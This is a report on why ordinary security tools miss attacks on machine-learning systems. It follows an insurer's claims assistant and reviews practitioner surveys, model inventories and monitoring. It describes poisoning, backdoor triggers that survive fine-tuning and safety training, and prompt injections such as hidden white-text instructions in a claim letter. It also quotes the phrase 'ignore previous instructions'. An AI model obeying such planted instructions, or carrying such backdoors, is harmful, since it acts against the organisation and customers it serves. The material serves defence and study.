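# Gaps in the Tools and Skills for Securing AI Systems

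## What there is to secure in a machine-learning system and what ordinary security tools can see

A machine-learning system is software that gets part of its behaviour from a trained model instead of from instructions a programmer wrote. The model learned that behaviour from data and stores it as weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large language model has billions of them. Insurers, banks and hospitals now run such models alongside their older software and protect the models mostly with security tools built for that older software.

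The phrase "AI security" covers two activities. Security of AI means protecting AI systems from attack, while AI for security means using AI to defend other systems, for instance by sorting through security alerts. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) labels these "Secure" and "Defend", and adds "Thwart" for resisting attackers who use AI. Many surveys mix security of AI with AI for security. If a company buys an AI product to triage its alerts, a survey may count the purchase as spending on AI security, even though it does not protect the company's own models.

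Suppose an insurer builds an assistant to help read claims. Each step of building it gives an attacker a different opening. First, the insurer downloads an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone may copy, from a model hub (a public site for trained models, such as Hugging Face). It then trains the model further on its own past claims (fine-tuning). Finally, it connects the model to the claims database so that the assistant can look up policies and update cases.

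### From training data to live queries

An outside developer trained the model on text from many websites. Poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on models, describes one route. Some publishers of training data distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so an attacker can buy a domain on the list and put new text there before the developer downloads it. A publisher can counter this by providing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the original content that the downloader checks. But a matching hash only proves that the content hasn't changed since the publisher recorded the hash, and finding poisoned text that was in the collection from the start may be very difficult. In any case, the insurer has no tools running at the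 developer's site.

Training turns the data into weights, and weights can hold a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the data, or by altering the weights directly and offering the result as a free model. A backdoor in the insurer's model might rate any claim as genuine if the letter contains an odd phrase. The attacker can easily submit that phrase, since any policyholder can file a claim. The insurer cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived a later user's fine-tuning, and others in which they survived additional safety training.

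To share the model, its publisher saves it as a model artefact, the file or set of files that holds a trained model. A malicious file is an artefact that contains an attacker's code. Some formats run that code when the victim loads the model. This attack requires little knowledge of machine learning. It targets the insurer's computer, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

Fine-tuning exposes the model to poisoning again, through the insurer's own records. A dishonest repair shop can plant training examples by putting the same unusual wording into years of successful invoices. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning at this stage can make a model mishandle requests that contain a particular word, and that the attacker may need to control only a small share of the data. Fine-tuning also puts data worth stealing into the weights, because language models memorise some of the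 text they are trained on. An attacker who already knows part of a record can sometimes get the model to complete it. Even learning that a person's record was in the training data (membership inference) can do harm. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis. An insurer that fine-tunes on medical claims faces much the same risk.

Once the insurer deploys the assistant, the application joins the insurer's standing instructions, the customer's letter and the database results into one text. Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it into the system, and indirect if the attacker plants it in a document that the system will read later. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's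 National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. A claimant could hide a similar instruction in white text on a white page, and also tell the assistant to attach the last ten settlements to its reply. The damage depends on which tools the insurer has connected to the assistant. David C reckons the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

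Evasion, which also happens at the stage of live queries, means crafting an input so that a model gives the wrong output. For example, researchers have altered stop signs so that image models mistook them for speed-limit signs. A claimant might reword an account of an accident until the assistant no longer marks it as suspicious. This is easier because the insurer uses an open-weight model, so the attacker can download the same base model and test different wordings in private. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some hostile inputs developed on open-weight models also work against systems whose weights the attacker has never seen, so fine-tuning the model may not protect the insurer.

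Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that an exact copy is impossible, and even a functionally equivalent one takes a prohibitive amount of computation in the general case. Researchers have still stolen simpler models, such as decision trees, from several online services. Here the base model is free, so the thief would want what fine-tuning added, which is the insurer's sense of which claims to pay. A rough copy might be enough, because the thief may mainly use it to practise evasion.

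### What the ordinary tools read

Endpoint protection monitors files and processes on laptops and servers for known malicious programs and suspicious behaviour. On the insurer's server, it detects a process opening a very large file and keeping the graphics chips busy, which is normal for a healthy model. Network and API security tools check who connects to what, how much data moves, and whether each request to an API (the interface through which programs call one another) is authorised and correctly formed.

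Code analysis reads source code without running it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft study based on interviews at 28 organisations, describes the usual procedure. The tool converts the code into a syntax tree, uses the tree to build a graph of possible execution paths, and searches the graph for violations of coding rules. The insurer's own code may be a few hundred lines that load the model and pass text to it, and those lines don't contain the reasons why the model pays one claim and queries another.

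A vulnerability scanner lists the software and versions on a machine and checks them against records of known flaws, chiefly the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that in 2020 organisations had no comparable way to scan for known weaknesses specific to models.

Logs from all these places go to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, where analysts search them. For example, when a server starts a new process, the operating system records and forwards the event, and an analyst's rule may flag it as abnormal. A SIEM holds only what somebody decided to log, and a standard server log doesn't include the letter the insurer's assistant read or the answer it gave.

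The entries below are inferences from the input each kind of tool takes, not results of product tests. A product with added features for models may do better.

| Attack | Endpoint protection | Network and API security | Code analysis | Vulnerability scanner | SIEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | No: altered records are ordinary data | Break-ins to the data store only; a false claim arrives by the normal route | No: the training code is unchanged | No: bad data has no version to look up | In part: logs may show who changed a record, not why |
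| Backdoor | No: the file contains different numbers, no recognisable malware | Sees the download, not what the weights do | No: the behaviour is not in source code | No: it checks software versions, not weights | Rarely: even a logged trigger can pass for ordinary text |
| Malicious file | In part: can catch what the code does once it runs | In part: sees the download and any call to the attacker's server | In part: finds an unsafe loading command, does not inspect the artefact | In part: finds a flawed loading library, not the hostile file | In part: records new processes and connections afterwards |
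| Evasion | No: the model's process runs normally | Sees a valid request; many retries may stand out | No: the weakness is in the weights | No: no flawed version to match | Only with logged inputs and outputs, and a wrong answer raises no error |
| Model extraction | No: no file leaves the server | In part: sees the volume of queries, unless the attacker spreads them over time and accounts | At most a missing limit on queries | No: the attacker uses the service as designed | In part: can count queries per account, cannot show their purpose |
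| Prompt injection | No, unless the model goes on to start an unusual process | In part: can block known phrases, which an attacker can reword | In part: shows where outside text enters the prompt, not whether the model will obey it | Only a recorded flaw in a particular product | In part: shows odd or failed tool calls, if the application logs them |

### Weights without rules, attacks without malformed requests

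In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server software. Siva Kumar and colleagues trace it to a one-line error in code that ran by default. An engineer could find and fix that line, and a scanner could then look for machines without the fix. Most ordinary security tools work in a similar way, relying on known bad code or a known flaw in a known version.

A backdoored model has no such line, because its behaviour lies in weights that nobody can read as rules. Comparing the file with a clean copy would show only that some numbers differ. Some researchers are trying to find traces of backdoors inside models, but Vassilev and colleagues list this as a proposed approach, and they consider ordinary artefact scanning helpful against only some of the risks. Finding a weakness may not lead to a repair. Megas and colleagues observe that flaws in AI systems tend to be harder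 to identify, verify and diagnose than flaws in other computer systems, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data.

The second difficulty is that the attack may be a well-formed request. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, the attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless application passes them to the database, which runs them. Vassilev and colleagues call the flaw behind prompt injection similar, since in both cases data and instructions share a channel. David C accepts the resemblance but thinks it is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database treats the user's input as data even if it contains commands. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, including both the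 insurer's instructions and the claimant's letter. Developers can make an attack harder by marking the letter as data or training the model to give priority to instructions. Blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is less effective because attackers can reword them endlessly.

Vassilev and colleagues write that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, where researchers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Researchers have also begun to prove limits on how well common defences can work. Organisations adopt many of these defences because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack technique can defeat them.

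Endpoint products and SIEMs also flag unusual behaviour, so they can catch some attacks that nobody has catalogued. This is probably the best hope for extending them to models. David C suggests logging the model's full inputs and outputs together with its tool and API calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, and the failed calls could reveal the attempt. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed carrying out the attacks that would hurt the organisation most, making sure that each leaves a trace in the system's telemetry (the records it emits as it runs), and sending those records to the SIEM.

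Logging practice has been slow to adapt to AI. NIST names fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring AI systems after deployment. It is still examining how logging should change for AI, according to MeriTalk's trade-press report *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The work could extend NIST's log-management guidance to events in a model's life cycle and to provenance, the verifiable evidence of who produced an artefact and what they made it from.

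### What the ordinary tools do cover

Someone who wants the insurer's claims data has easier options than poisoning a language model. An employee may enter a password on a fake login page. An administrator may have left the model's server open to the internet, or the server may run an old version of a machine-learning library with a published flaw. Sign-in logs can reveal the stolen password in use, a network scan finds the open server, and a vulnerability scanner finds the library. Vassilev and colleagues write that AI is software and inherits the weaknesses of software. They cite studies of real vulnerabilities to argue for defending the whole system, including networks and storage.

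These tools also protect the model. A thief with a stolen cloud password could copy the insurer's weights, which would produce a better copy than any number of queries, or replace them with a backdoored set. Either act moves or changes a large file, and endpoint and network tools can record that without analyzing the file's contents.

Ordinary access control helps even against prompt injection, which no filter reliably stops. David C recommends fixed safeguards outside the model, and passes on a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, while the insurer's assistant reads a claimant's letter, its database account can open only that claimant's file. If the letter contains a hidden request for the last ten settlements, the model may well query the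 database for them, but the database will reject the query and can record the rejection in a log that the SIEM already collects.

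## What practitioners and security leaders say they lack

People who work with ordinary security tools also report their limits when researchers ask. The 2020 Microsoft study covered 28 organisations, and security companies have since run many surveys of their own. Respondents mostly agree that organisations protect their models with tools they already had, but they agree much less on how much harm this does.

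### The Microsoft interviews of 2020

At each of 28 organisations, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 had fairly mature machine-learning projects, and 18 had more than 1,000 employees.

The Microsoft team gives two versions of the study's main figure. In the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models. In the findings, the figure is 22 of 25, because three government organisations gave no satisfactory answer. Perhaps somebody added those three to the 22, which would count a missing answer as a "no". The table beside the 22-of-25 figure also covers a different question, whether the organisation secures its machine-learning systems today, with 3 answering yes and 22 no. An organisation could take some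 steps to secure its systems and still lack the right tools. The share is just under nine in ten in both versions, so the slip hardly changes the conclusion, but the detailed results only support "22 of 25". Two other tables, on the types of organisation and the most feared attack, add up to 29 instead of 28.

Only 5 of the 28 organisations had working knowledge of attacks on models, and only 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem. The sample leaned towards organisations focused on security, with ten cybersecurity firms and no startups, so organisations in general were probably less prepared.

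Some interviewees didn't know there was anything to buy or build. Many security analysts assumed that the popular toolkits for building models were already hardened against attack because companies like Google and Facebook had released them. One organisation that rented its models from a cloud provider expected the provider to secure them.

The team also asked which attack would hurt the organisation most. Poisoning got 10 votes and model stealing 6. Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) and backdoors got 4 each, membership inference 3 and evasion 2. Nobody chose an attack on the supply chain, the route by which models and their components reach the organisation. Some may still have worried about the supply chain, because each organisation could pick only one attack and the list had separate entries for backdoored models and the supply chain, although the team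 cites the same research paper as its example of both. Someone worried about downloading a backdoored model could have picked either. The team suspects that poisoning got the most votes because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot suspended after users taught it to misbehave.

Siva Kumar and colleagues then went through the tools that engineers use to secure ordinary software and looked for a counterpart for models.

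| Task | What ordinary software had | The gap for models in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared attack catalogue | MITRE ATT&CK, a searchable collection of attackers' techniques with ideas for detecting them | Many research papers, no catalogue that analysts used |
| Secure coding rules | Established guidance for languages such as Python and C | Sparse guidance; TensorFlow was the only toolkit with a consolidated version |
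| Code analysis | Tools that find flaws before the code runs | A few libraries for attacking a model in tests, little that works without running it |
| Logging | System events that flow into the SIEM | Developers had yet to decide which model events to record and export |
| Detection rules | Sigma, a common format for sharing them | No shared rules for attacks on models |
| Automated tests | Security checks at each step of building and releasing software | Attack tests were not yet a routine part of release |
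| Red teaming (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) | Standard for critical applications | Facebook had started a team; few others had tried |
| Vulnerability records | CVE identifiers and severity scores | No comparable tracking, no clear way to score, no scanner |
| Incident response | Find the affected machines and disconnect them | Hard to isolate a model that other systems depend on |
| Forensics | Established ways to find the root cause | No agreement on which evidence to collect: the model file, the queries, the training data |
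| Repair | Regular patches | No guidelines for patching a model or checking the result |

The list draws on the interviews, but it follows the stages of the Security Development Lifecycle, the process Microsoft devised for ordinary software after the Code Red worm. The team mostly doesn't report how many interviewees asked for a given item, so the interviews are good evidence that organisations felt unequipped but weaker evidence that they needed these eleven things. Organising the list this way also assumes that each tool for ordinary software has a useful counterpart for models, which is doubtful for some items. For instance, the team couldn't say how an engineer would show that a patched model performs as well as the old one and no longer has the same weakness.

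### How many had met an attack

A company that has never noticed an attack on its models has little reason to pay for AI security. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports an anonymous questionnaire in which 24 of 139 practitioners (17.3%) said someone had circumvented their AI-based workflows, products or systems.

When asked what had happened, only five of the 24 respondents (3.6% of the full sample) described attacks on machine learning. Nine left the field blank or wrote something too vague to interpret, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Two of the five machine learning cases involved self-driving cars misreading images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. The other three involved job seekers who flooded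 a recruitment system to find out what worked, models that somebody had retrained to give false outputs, and workers hired to label training data who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

Surveys that ask about AI incidents without follow-up questions can overcount attacks on AI models. Only about a fifth of the "yes" answers that Grosse and colleagues received turned out to describe such an attack. Information Age's *Half of cyber experts ready to quit* reports that 44% of 1,400 security professionals told the security firm Proofpoint of a "confirmed or suspect AI-related incident". That wording includes suspicions and, presumably, phishing emails that criminals wrote with a chatbot. The ratio need not be the same in Proofpoint's survey, but the share of respondents who had a model attacked could easily be a small fraction of 44%.

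About 17% of the practitioners thought an attack on their AI systems within a year was likely or very likely, and half thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked them for the most pressing security challenge. They mentioned data 52 times, often in answers as brief as "data leak", ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times, and attacks on machine learning 21 times.

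People who knew more about attacks on models tended to worry about them more. The survey can't establish whether they see a danger that others overlook or overrate the threat because they study it. It included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Some respondents rated even this as highly relevant, though respondents overall took it less seriously than the real attacks.

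The sample probably overstates awareness. The researchers began with their own contacts, then messaged members of online communities, including one for a toolbox for testing attacks on models. Nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined because they knew too little or found the topic irrelevant to them. However, the sample could understate the number of attacks. Most respondents built models or did research on them, and only about a third claimed knowledge of security. A data scientist filling in the form might never have heard of an attack that the company's security team caught.

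Respondents who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders had no access to the training data, and those who dismissed evasion most often said that outsiders had no access to the inputs. These reasons make sense for a model that a hospital trains on its own clinical studies and uses internally, but not for the insurer's assistant, whose base model was trained on public websites and which processes letters from any policyholder. Grosse and colleagues didn't ask about prompt injection, so their low numbers may not apply to companies that now run language models.

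### The surveys of 2026

The security company Pentera surveyed 300 US security leaders, and Ryan Dory, a director there, reported the results in The Hacker News in March 2026. Three-quarters relied on what Dory calls legacy controls to protect AI systems, meaning tools for endpoints, applications, cloud services or APIs. Only 11% had tools designed specifically for AI infrastructure. The main obstacles they named were a lack of expertise (50%), limited visibility into how the organisation uses AI (48%), a lack of AI-specific tools (36%) and budget (17%).

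The site labels the article as a partner contribution. Pentera sells software that tests a company's defences by attacking them, and Dory concludes that organisations need more expertise and better ways to validate their controls. Pentera also chose the questions and which answers to feature, though this doesn't make the numbers false. Dory takes the 17% as a sign that many organisations are willing to invest, but it could also mean that few of them have asked for a price yet.

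The figures are also weaker evidence of demand for AI-specific tools than they first appear. If 11% of these leaders have such tools, 89% do not, and at most 36% named the lack of them as a top obstacle. So at least 53% had no AI-specific tools and did not name this as a top obstacle. Some may have ranked it just below the obstacles they chose. Others may think their existing tools are good enough, which could be true for a few of them.

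A less promotional survey supports the same basic pattern. *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* describes a 2026 survey by Zeltser and Sounil Yu of more than 300 security professionals. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by features built in by AI and cloud providers, controls built in-house and, last, specialised AI security products. Pentera's featured figures don't include provider features or in-house controls, which might account for some of the 14% of leaders who fall into neither of its groups. Zeltser advises readers to check whether a tool they already run covers an asset before they look for a new one.

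Yu and Zeltser recruited respondents through an open invitation, *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, in which Zeltser offered anyone whose job includes securing AI a comparison with their peers in return for answering ten questions. People who accepted probably care more about the subject than most, so the use of specialised products may be even lower among other practitioners.

Respondents to Yu and Zeltser's survey were least likely to have dedicated controls for the layer that connects a model to its tools, the credentials an AI agent acts with, and the prompts, documents and memory the model works from. When asked what worried them most, they most often named the credentials and this working data. In the insurer's case, the working data includes the claimant's letter, which is where an indirect prompt injection would be.

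O'Reilly Media, which sells technical books and training, surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026, and its Mike Loukides discussed the results in *The State of AI Security* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026), 49% counted data leaking through commercial AI tools among their main concerns, and just as many worried about staff trusting unchecked AI output. Only 11% named prompt injection. For AI agents, the top worry was excessive permissions or the lack of a clear owner, followed by poor monitoring.

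Only 7% said they had no skills gap, but this doesn't mean that 93% lack the skills to secure AI systems. The most common wish was to get more out of the AI tools they already had, which is largely a wish for better AI for security. Many respondents may also have no model to protect, since an O'Reilly form titled *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, probably the one behind these results, screens them by asking only whether cybersecurity is part of their job. Sivesind (2024) reported that 33.9% of technology professionals in O'Reilly's 2024 survey saw a shortage of AI security skills, but comparing the two results wouldn't show a trend because the 2024 survey covered a broader group of over 1,300 people and worded the question differently.

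Loukides thinks 11% is too low for prompt injection. He cites research that found hidden text meant to fool an AI in roughly one résumé in a hundred. At that rate, an employer with 10,000 applicants a year would receive about a hundred attempts, though the figure doesn't measure how many worked. The insurer might see something similar in its claims, where more money is at stake.

Worry about data exposure recurs across these surveys. In 2026 it also topped the list in Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*, at 61%, ahead of poisoning and other threats to model integrity (34%) and the AI supply chain (23%). Darktrace is another vendor, but Grosse and colleagues, most of whom worked at universities or a research centre, got a similar result in 2022 from an open-ended question. Much of this worry concerns employees who paste company data into a chatbot. This is a real problem, but it can happen without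 an attack on the model, and a tool that detects poisoning or evasion would not prevent it.

Small changes in wording also produce very different figures. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports that only 6% of more than 100 security leaders surveyed by SandboxAQ had a "comprehensive, AI-native security strategy". A company could easily have one of Pentera's AI-specific tools without having such a strategy. Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* (2026) gives NetFoundry's figure that 15% were very confident that their existing tools could protect AI deployments. In a Palo Alto Networks survey, 97% were at least somewhat confident that they could carry out a strategy for protecting their AI applications and supply chain. The same people could give both answers, since "somewhat confident" is a weak claim.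 SandboxAQ, NetFoundry and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products.

Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (2026) reports that only 36% of the organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey could monitor the behaviour of AI in production, and that 40% had been unable to reconstruct what an agent did. One reason is that 53% of engineers let agents work under the engineer's own identity, so the log doesn't show who acted. These figures deserve more weight than the ones on confidence, even though a vendor collected both. Whether an organisation can reconstruct an agent's actions is a factual question, and someone there has usually tried, so respondents are less likely to answer from a general impression.

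The logging gap in the 2020 list therefore remains for many organisations. Corey Thuen, who runs the log-analysis company Gravwell, complains in IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity* that AI providers won't give customers logs of what a model did or of the prompts their own staff sent. His company would benefit if they did, and his claim probably doesn't hold for every provider. The insurer runs an open-weight model on its own server, so it can log whatever it likes without depending on a provider.

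### The dispute over AI-specific tools

Some researchers and practitioners think the lack of specialised tools matters less than vendors claim, because attackers rarely need specialised methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) makes the most detailed case for this view. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would shift a model's output. An attacker who can compute it can find a nearly invisible change that makes the model fail, and many research papers on evasion study such attacks. One author worked at Robust Intelligence, a company that sold protection for models, so commercial interest does not obviously explain the paper's position.

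Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. In August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports, "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. They then looked at a commercial detector that uses image recognition to spot phishing pages (fake login pages). In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages, and the researchers reviewed about half of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasion. The attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched a company's logo, changed the lettering of its name, or left the name out. None of these changes seemed to require computing a gradient, though the researchers admit they can't be certain, because it is extremely hard to tell a computed change from a good guess.

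A criminal who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has no economic reason to develop a mathematical attack. Many models also sit behind ordinary defences. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, illegitimate access and unusual activity before the model that judges the content becomes the main obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues describe those earlier layers as mostly well-known security practice. According to *SEC536*, a SANS course on attacking AI systems, Sounil Yu similarly thinks that many of the problems with language models come from weak foundations that existed well before them.

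However, a blurred logo that fools an image classifier is still evasion. The method is crude, but it targets the model, and endpoint protection would not detect anything wrong with the picture. The phishing study is therefore a good argument against spending much on defences designed only for gradient-based attacks, but it gives little support for relying on ordinary tools alone. The study also started from pages for which the detector gave uncertain results, so it would have excluded any fake page that an attacker had caused the detector to classify as harmless with high confidence.

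Ordinary weaknesses are common in AI systems. Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026) reports that the cloud security company Orca found at least one known vulnerability in the AI software packages of 81.2% of companies running them, and that 99.9% of alerts with an available fix remained unpatched. The second figure depends heavily on how Orca counts. If an alert drops out of the data once a company fixes the problem, nearly all the remaining alerts will be unpatched, however diligent companies are. Both figures also measure exposure rather than actual attacks.

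More recent incident data doesn't settle the matter. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a well-known expert ranking of risks with 6,639 public records. The ranking comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and both authors help lead the project behind it. Agreement between the experts and the records was about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the margin of error included zero. This is weak evidence that experts worry about the wrong things, because only about 29 people voted and 95% of the records came from databases of software vulnerabilities. Those databases list flaws that someone found and reported, whether or not anyone exploited them. If a repair shop poisoned the insurer's fine-tuning data, it would almost certainly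 never appear there. Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate how many poisoning cases their method missed, so they ranked poisoning on the experts' vote alone.

The AI Incident Database has also grown. As of March 2026, it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database covers harms of every kind, so the totals alone don't show how many incidents involved an attack.

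As defenders of specialised tools point out, these records leave out the attacks nobody can detect. The surveys give this some support, since an organisation that can't reconstruct what its own agent did is unlikely to report that somebody manipulated it. A low count is therefore weak evidence of safety, but that gives no reason to think the true number is high. A vendor could use the same argument about undetected attacks to sell protection against almost anything.

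Whether a lack of recorded attacks is good evidence that none occurred depends on the kind of attack. A competitor who copies a model through its query interface leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. A backdoor has no effect until somebody uses its trigger. For these attacks, a lack of records is very weak evidence. A prompt injection that makes an assistant pay a false claim is more likely to be noticed, because money leaves the company and an auditor may eventually ask why. Even then, the auditor might attribute the payment to an ordinary mistake by the model, much as the respondents in the self-driving cases couldn't tell an attack from a malfunction.

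For the insurer, the evidence favours first patching the known flaws and restricting the assistant's permissions, since these steps are useful whichever side is right. The next most useful step is keeping records of the assistant's inputs, outputs and tool calls. This is specific to AI but doesn't require a specialised product, and an analyst can search the records for hidden instructions in claimants' letters. After a year, the insurer would be able to judge its need for a prompt-injection filter better from this work than from any of these surveys.

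## Keeping an inventory of models and monitoring how they run

An AI inventory lists the models and AI services an organisation uses. The organisation needs one because it can't monitor, patch or control access to systems it doesn't know about. The insurer can log its claims assistant because it knows the assistant exists, but it may not know about a model that a marketing analyst rents on a company credit card, or a chatbot that a claims handler uses to shorten letters. An entry is most useful if it includes a responsible person, the model's version, the data the system can read and the records it can change. An AI bill of materials also lists the components inside each system.

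### Finding the AI an organisation uses

No single record covers everything, so a security team usually has to piece the inventory together from several.

Network logs show which outside addresses the company's devices contacted. The insurer's team can compare these with a list of known AI services and quickly find the popular chatbots. The logs don't cover a handler's phone on a mobile network, and a model run on a laptop leaves no trace in them after the download. AI features that a supplier adds to existing software are also hard to spot, since the traffic may go to the same address as before. Encryption usually hides the text and the account, so if a handler uses a personal account for a chatbot that the insurer also pays for, the log entries may look the same as those from the company account.

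Cloud accounts list the model services and graphics chips that the insurer rents. Checking these lists is a good way to find what its own developers have deployed, but it misses any account the team doesn't know about, such as one a department opened with its own card. It can also miss a small model on an ordinary server, which looks like any other program.

A search of the company's code repositories finds commands that call AI services and libraries that load models. It misses the code a data scientist keeps on a laptop, and it can't cover a supplier's product because the company doesn't have that code. It also finds abandoned projects, because code that calls a model can stay in a repository after people stop running it.

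Purchase records cover suppliers' products, including those that run entirely on the supplier's machines. They miss free services, and a product on an expense claim may be listed only as "software subscription". A supplier can also switch on an AI feature under an existing contract, without a new invoice.

These records have different gaps, so disagreements between them are worth following up. For example, an invoice from an AI company with no matching network traffic suggests that staff either use the service from somewhere the logs don't cover or have stopped using it. Asking staff also helps, at least if they don't expect to be punished for answering.

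Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) covers 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals. To find unapproved AI tools, 31% relied on reviewing logs afterwards and 27% used a gateway that detects them in real time. Another 21% could not detect them at all. Netskope, which supported the report, sells such gateways and other tools for monitoring and controlling the use of cloud and AI services.

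Only 6% said they saw all AI activity, including prompts, uploads and calls between programs. Another 45% could see the use of approved applications but had blind spots elsewhere, 35% saw only the network addresses that traffic went to, and 14% saw nothing useful. The report's headline figure, that 94% lack complete visibility, groups companies that have a few blind spots with those that see nothing. The 49% who saw network addresses at best is a more informative figure. It is close to the 48% of security leaders in Pentera's survey who named limited visibility as an obstacle, although the two questions differ. The claim that 88% cannot reliably tell personal accounts from corporate ones has a similar problem, because it includes people who can do so for some applications and people who weren't sure.

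The survey results probably don't support the report's claim that banning AI agents often drives their use underground. The report points out that 10% of respondents prohibit agents and 23% report agents that the IT department doesn't know about. But the five answers to this question add up to 100%, so each respondent presumably chose only one, which would mean that the 23% are different organisations from the 10% with a ban. The 23% is also a rough figure, because IT professionals can report agents unknown to IT only by guessing or after somebody has discovered them.

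The answers on permissions are probably more reliable, because an administrator can look them up. AI tools could make changes in collaboration software at 53% of organisations, in email at 40% and in code repositories at 25%. At 8% they could change the identity provider, the system that controls who can sign in to which services. An agent with that permission can create user accounts. An inventory that lists only product names would not distinguish such an agent from a chatbot that edits letters.

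### From a recorded request to an alert

Once the insurer knows which models it runs, it can start to monitor them. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond.

In the define stage, someone decides what to measure and what counts as normal. The insurer's data scientist might choose the assistant's response time, the length of incoming letters, the number of database lookups per letter and the share of claims the assistant recommends paying. She takes one ordinary month as the baseline. If the assistant recommended paying 60% of claims that month, she might set an alert at 70%. Naveed and colleagues found that people mostly choose the metrics by hand and get some help from software in setting baselines and thresholds.

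In the observe stage, the application emits a record of each request, and a program collects the records. In the detect stage, another program computes the metrics every hour or every day and compares them with the thresholds. The program can check response times and lookups immediately, but not accuracy, because nobody knows the right answer until a claims handler has settled the case, perhaps weeks later. If a fraud goes undetected, nobody ever learns the right answer. Teams therefore rely on stand-ins such as the share of claims recommended for payment, which can change for many harmless reasons.

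When a metric crosses its threshold, the notify stage sends a message to whoever is on duty. For a model, this is often the engineer who maintains it. A security analyst gets the message only if somebody has connected the monitor to the SIEM. Who receives the message can matter a great deal. If database lookups suddenly double, an engineer may suspect a bug in the latest release, while an analyst might wonder whether a claimant's letter contains instructions.

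In the analyse stage, someone then reads the logs to work out what happened, and this work is still largely manual. The automated responses in the review are mainly guardrails (filters that block some inputs or outputs) and retraining on newer data. Retraining makes sense when customers' behaviour changes, but it could make an attack worse. If dishonest claimants caused the change, the insurer would be training the assistant on their letters, in effect poisoning its own model. A person should find out why the data changed before anyone retrains the model on it.

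### The fields an analyst needs

Suppose that in June the assistant recommends paying a false claim, and in August an auditor asks whether the letter contained a hidden instruction. To answer, a security analyst needs to know who sent the letter, everything the model read, which tools it called and which version was running.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry. It records each operation as a span, which has a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for calls to generative models. The table compares the analyst's needs with the conventions as they stood in April 2026.

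| What the analyst needs | Question it answers | What the conventions supply |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who sent the letter, and with whose permissions did the assistant act? | No field for the end user in the list for model calls; a conversation ID when available |
| Full input | Did the text contain a hidden instruction? | A field that is off by default; the logging software may let users shorten it |
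| Retrieved documents | Did the instruction come from a file that the assistant looked up? | A field that is off by default; each entry should have at least an ID and a relevance score |
| Tool calls | What did the assistant do? | A separate type of operation for running a tool; the recorded messages can also hold the call and its result, but they are off by default |
| Model version | Did somebody change the model? | The name of the model requested, when available, and preferably the name of the one that answered; no fingerprint of the weights |

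The conventions include fields for most of what the analyst needs, but a developer has to turn on the most important ones. Greptime (2026), which makes a database for such records, describes the library that records calls to OpenAI's models as the most mature of its kind. Even this library leaves out prompts and answers unless the developer enables them. An organisation can therefore follow the standard and collect response times and token counts, but still have no text to search for hidden instructions.

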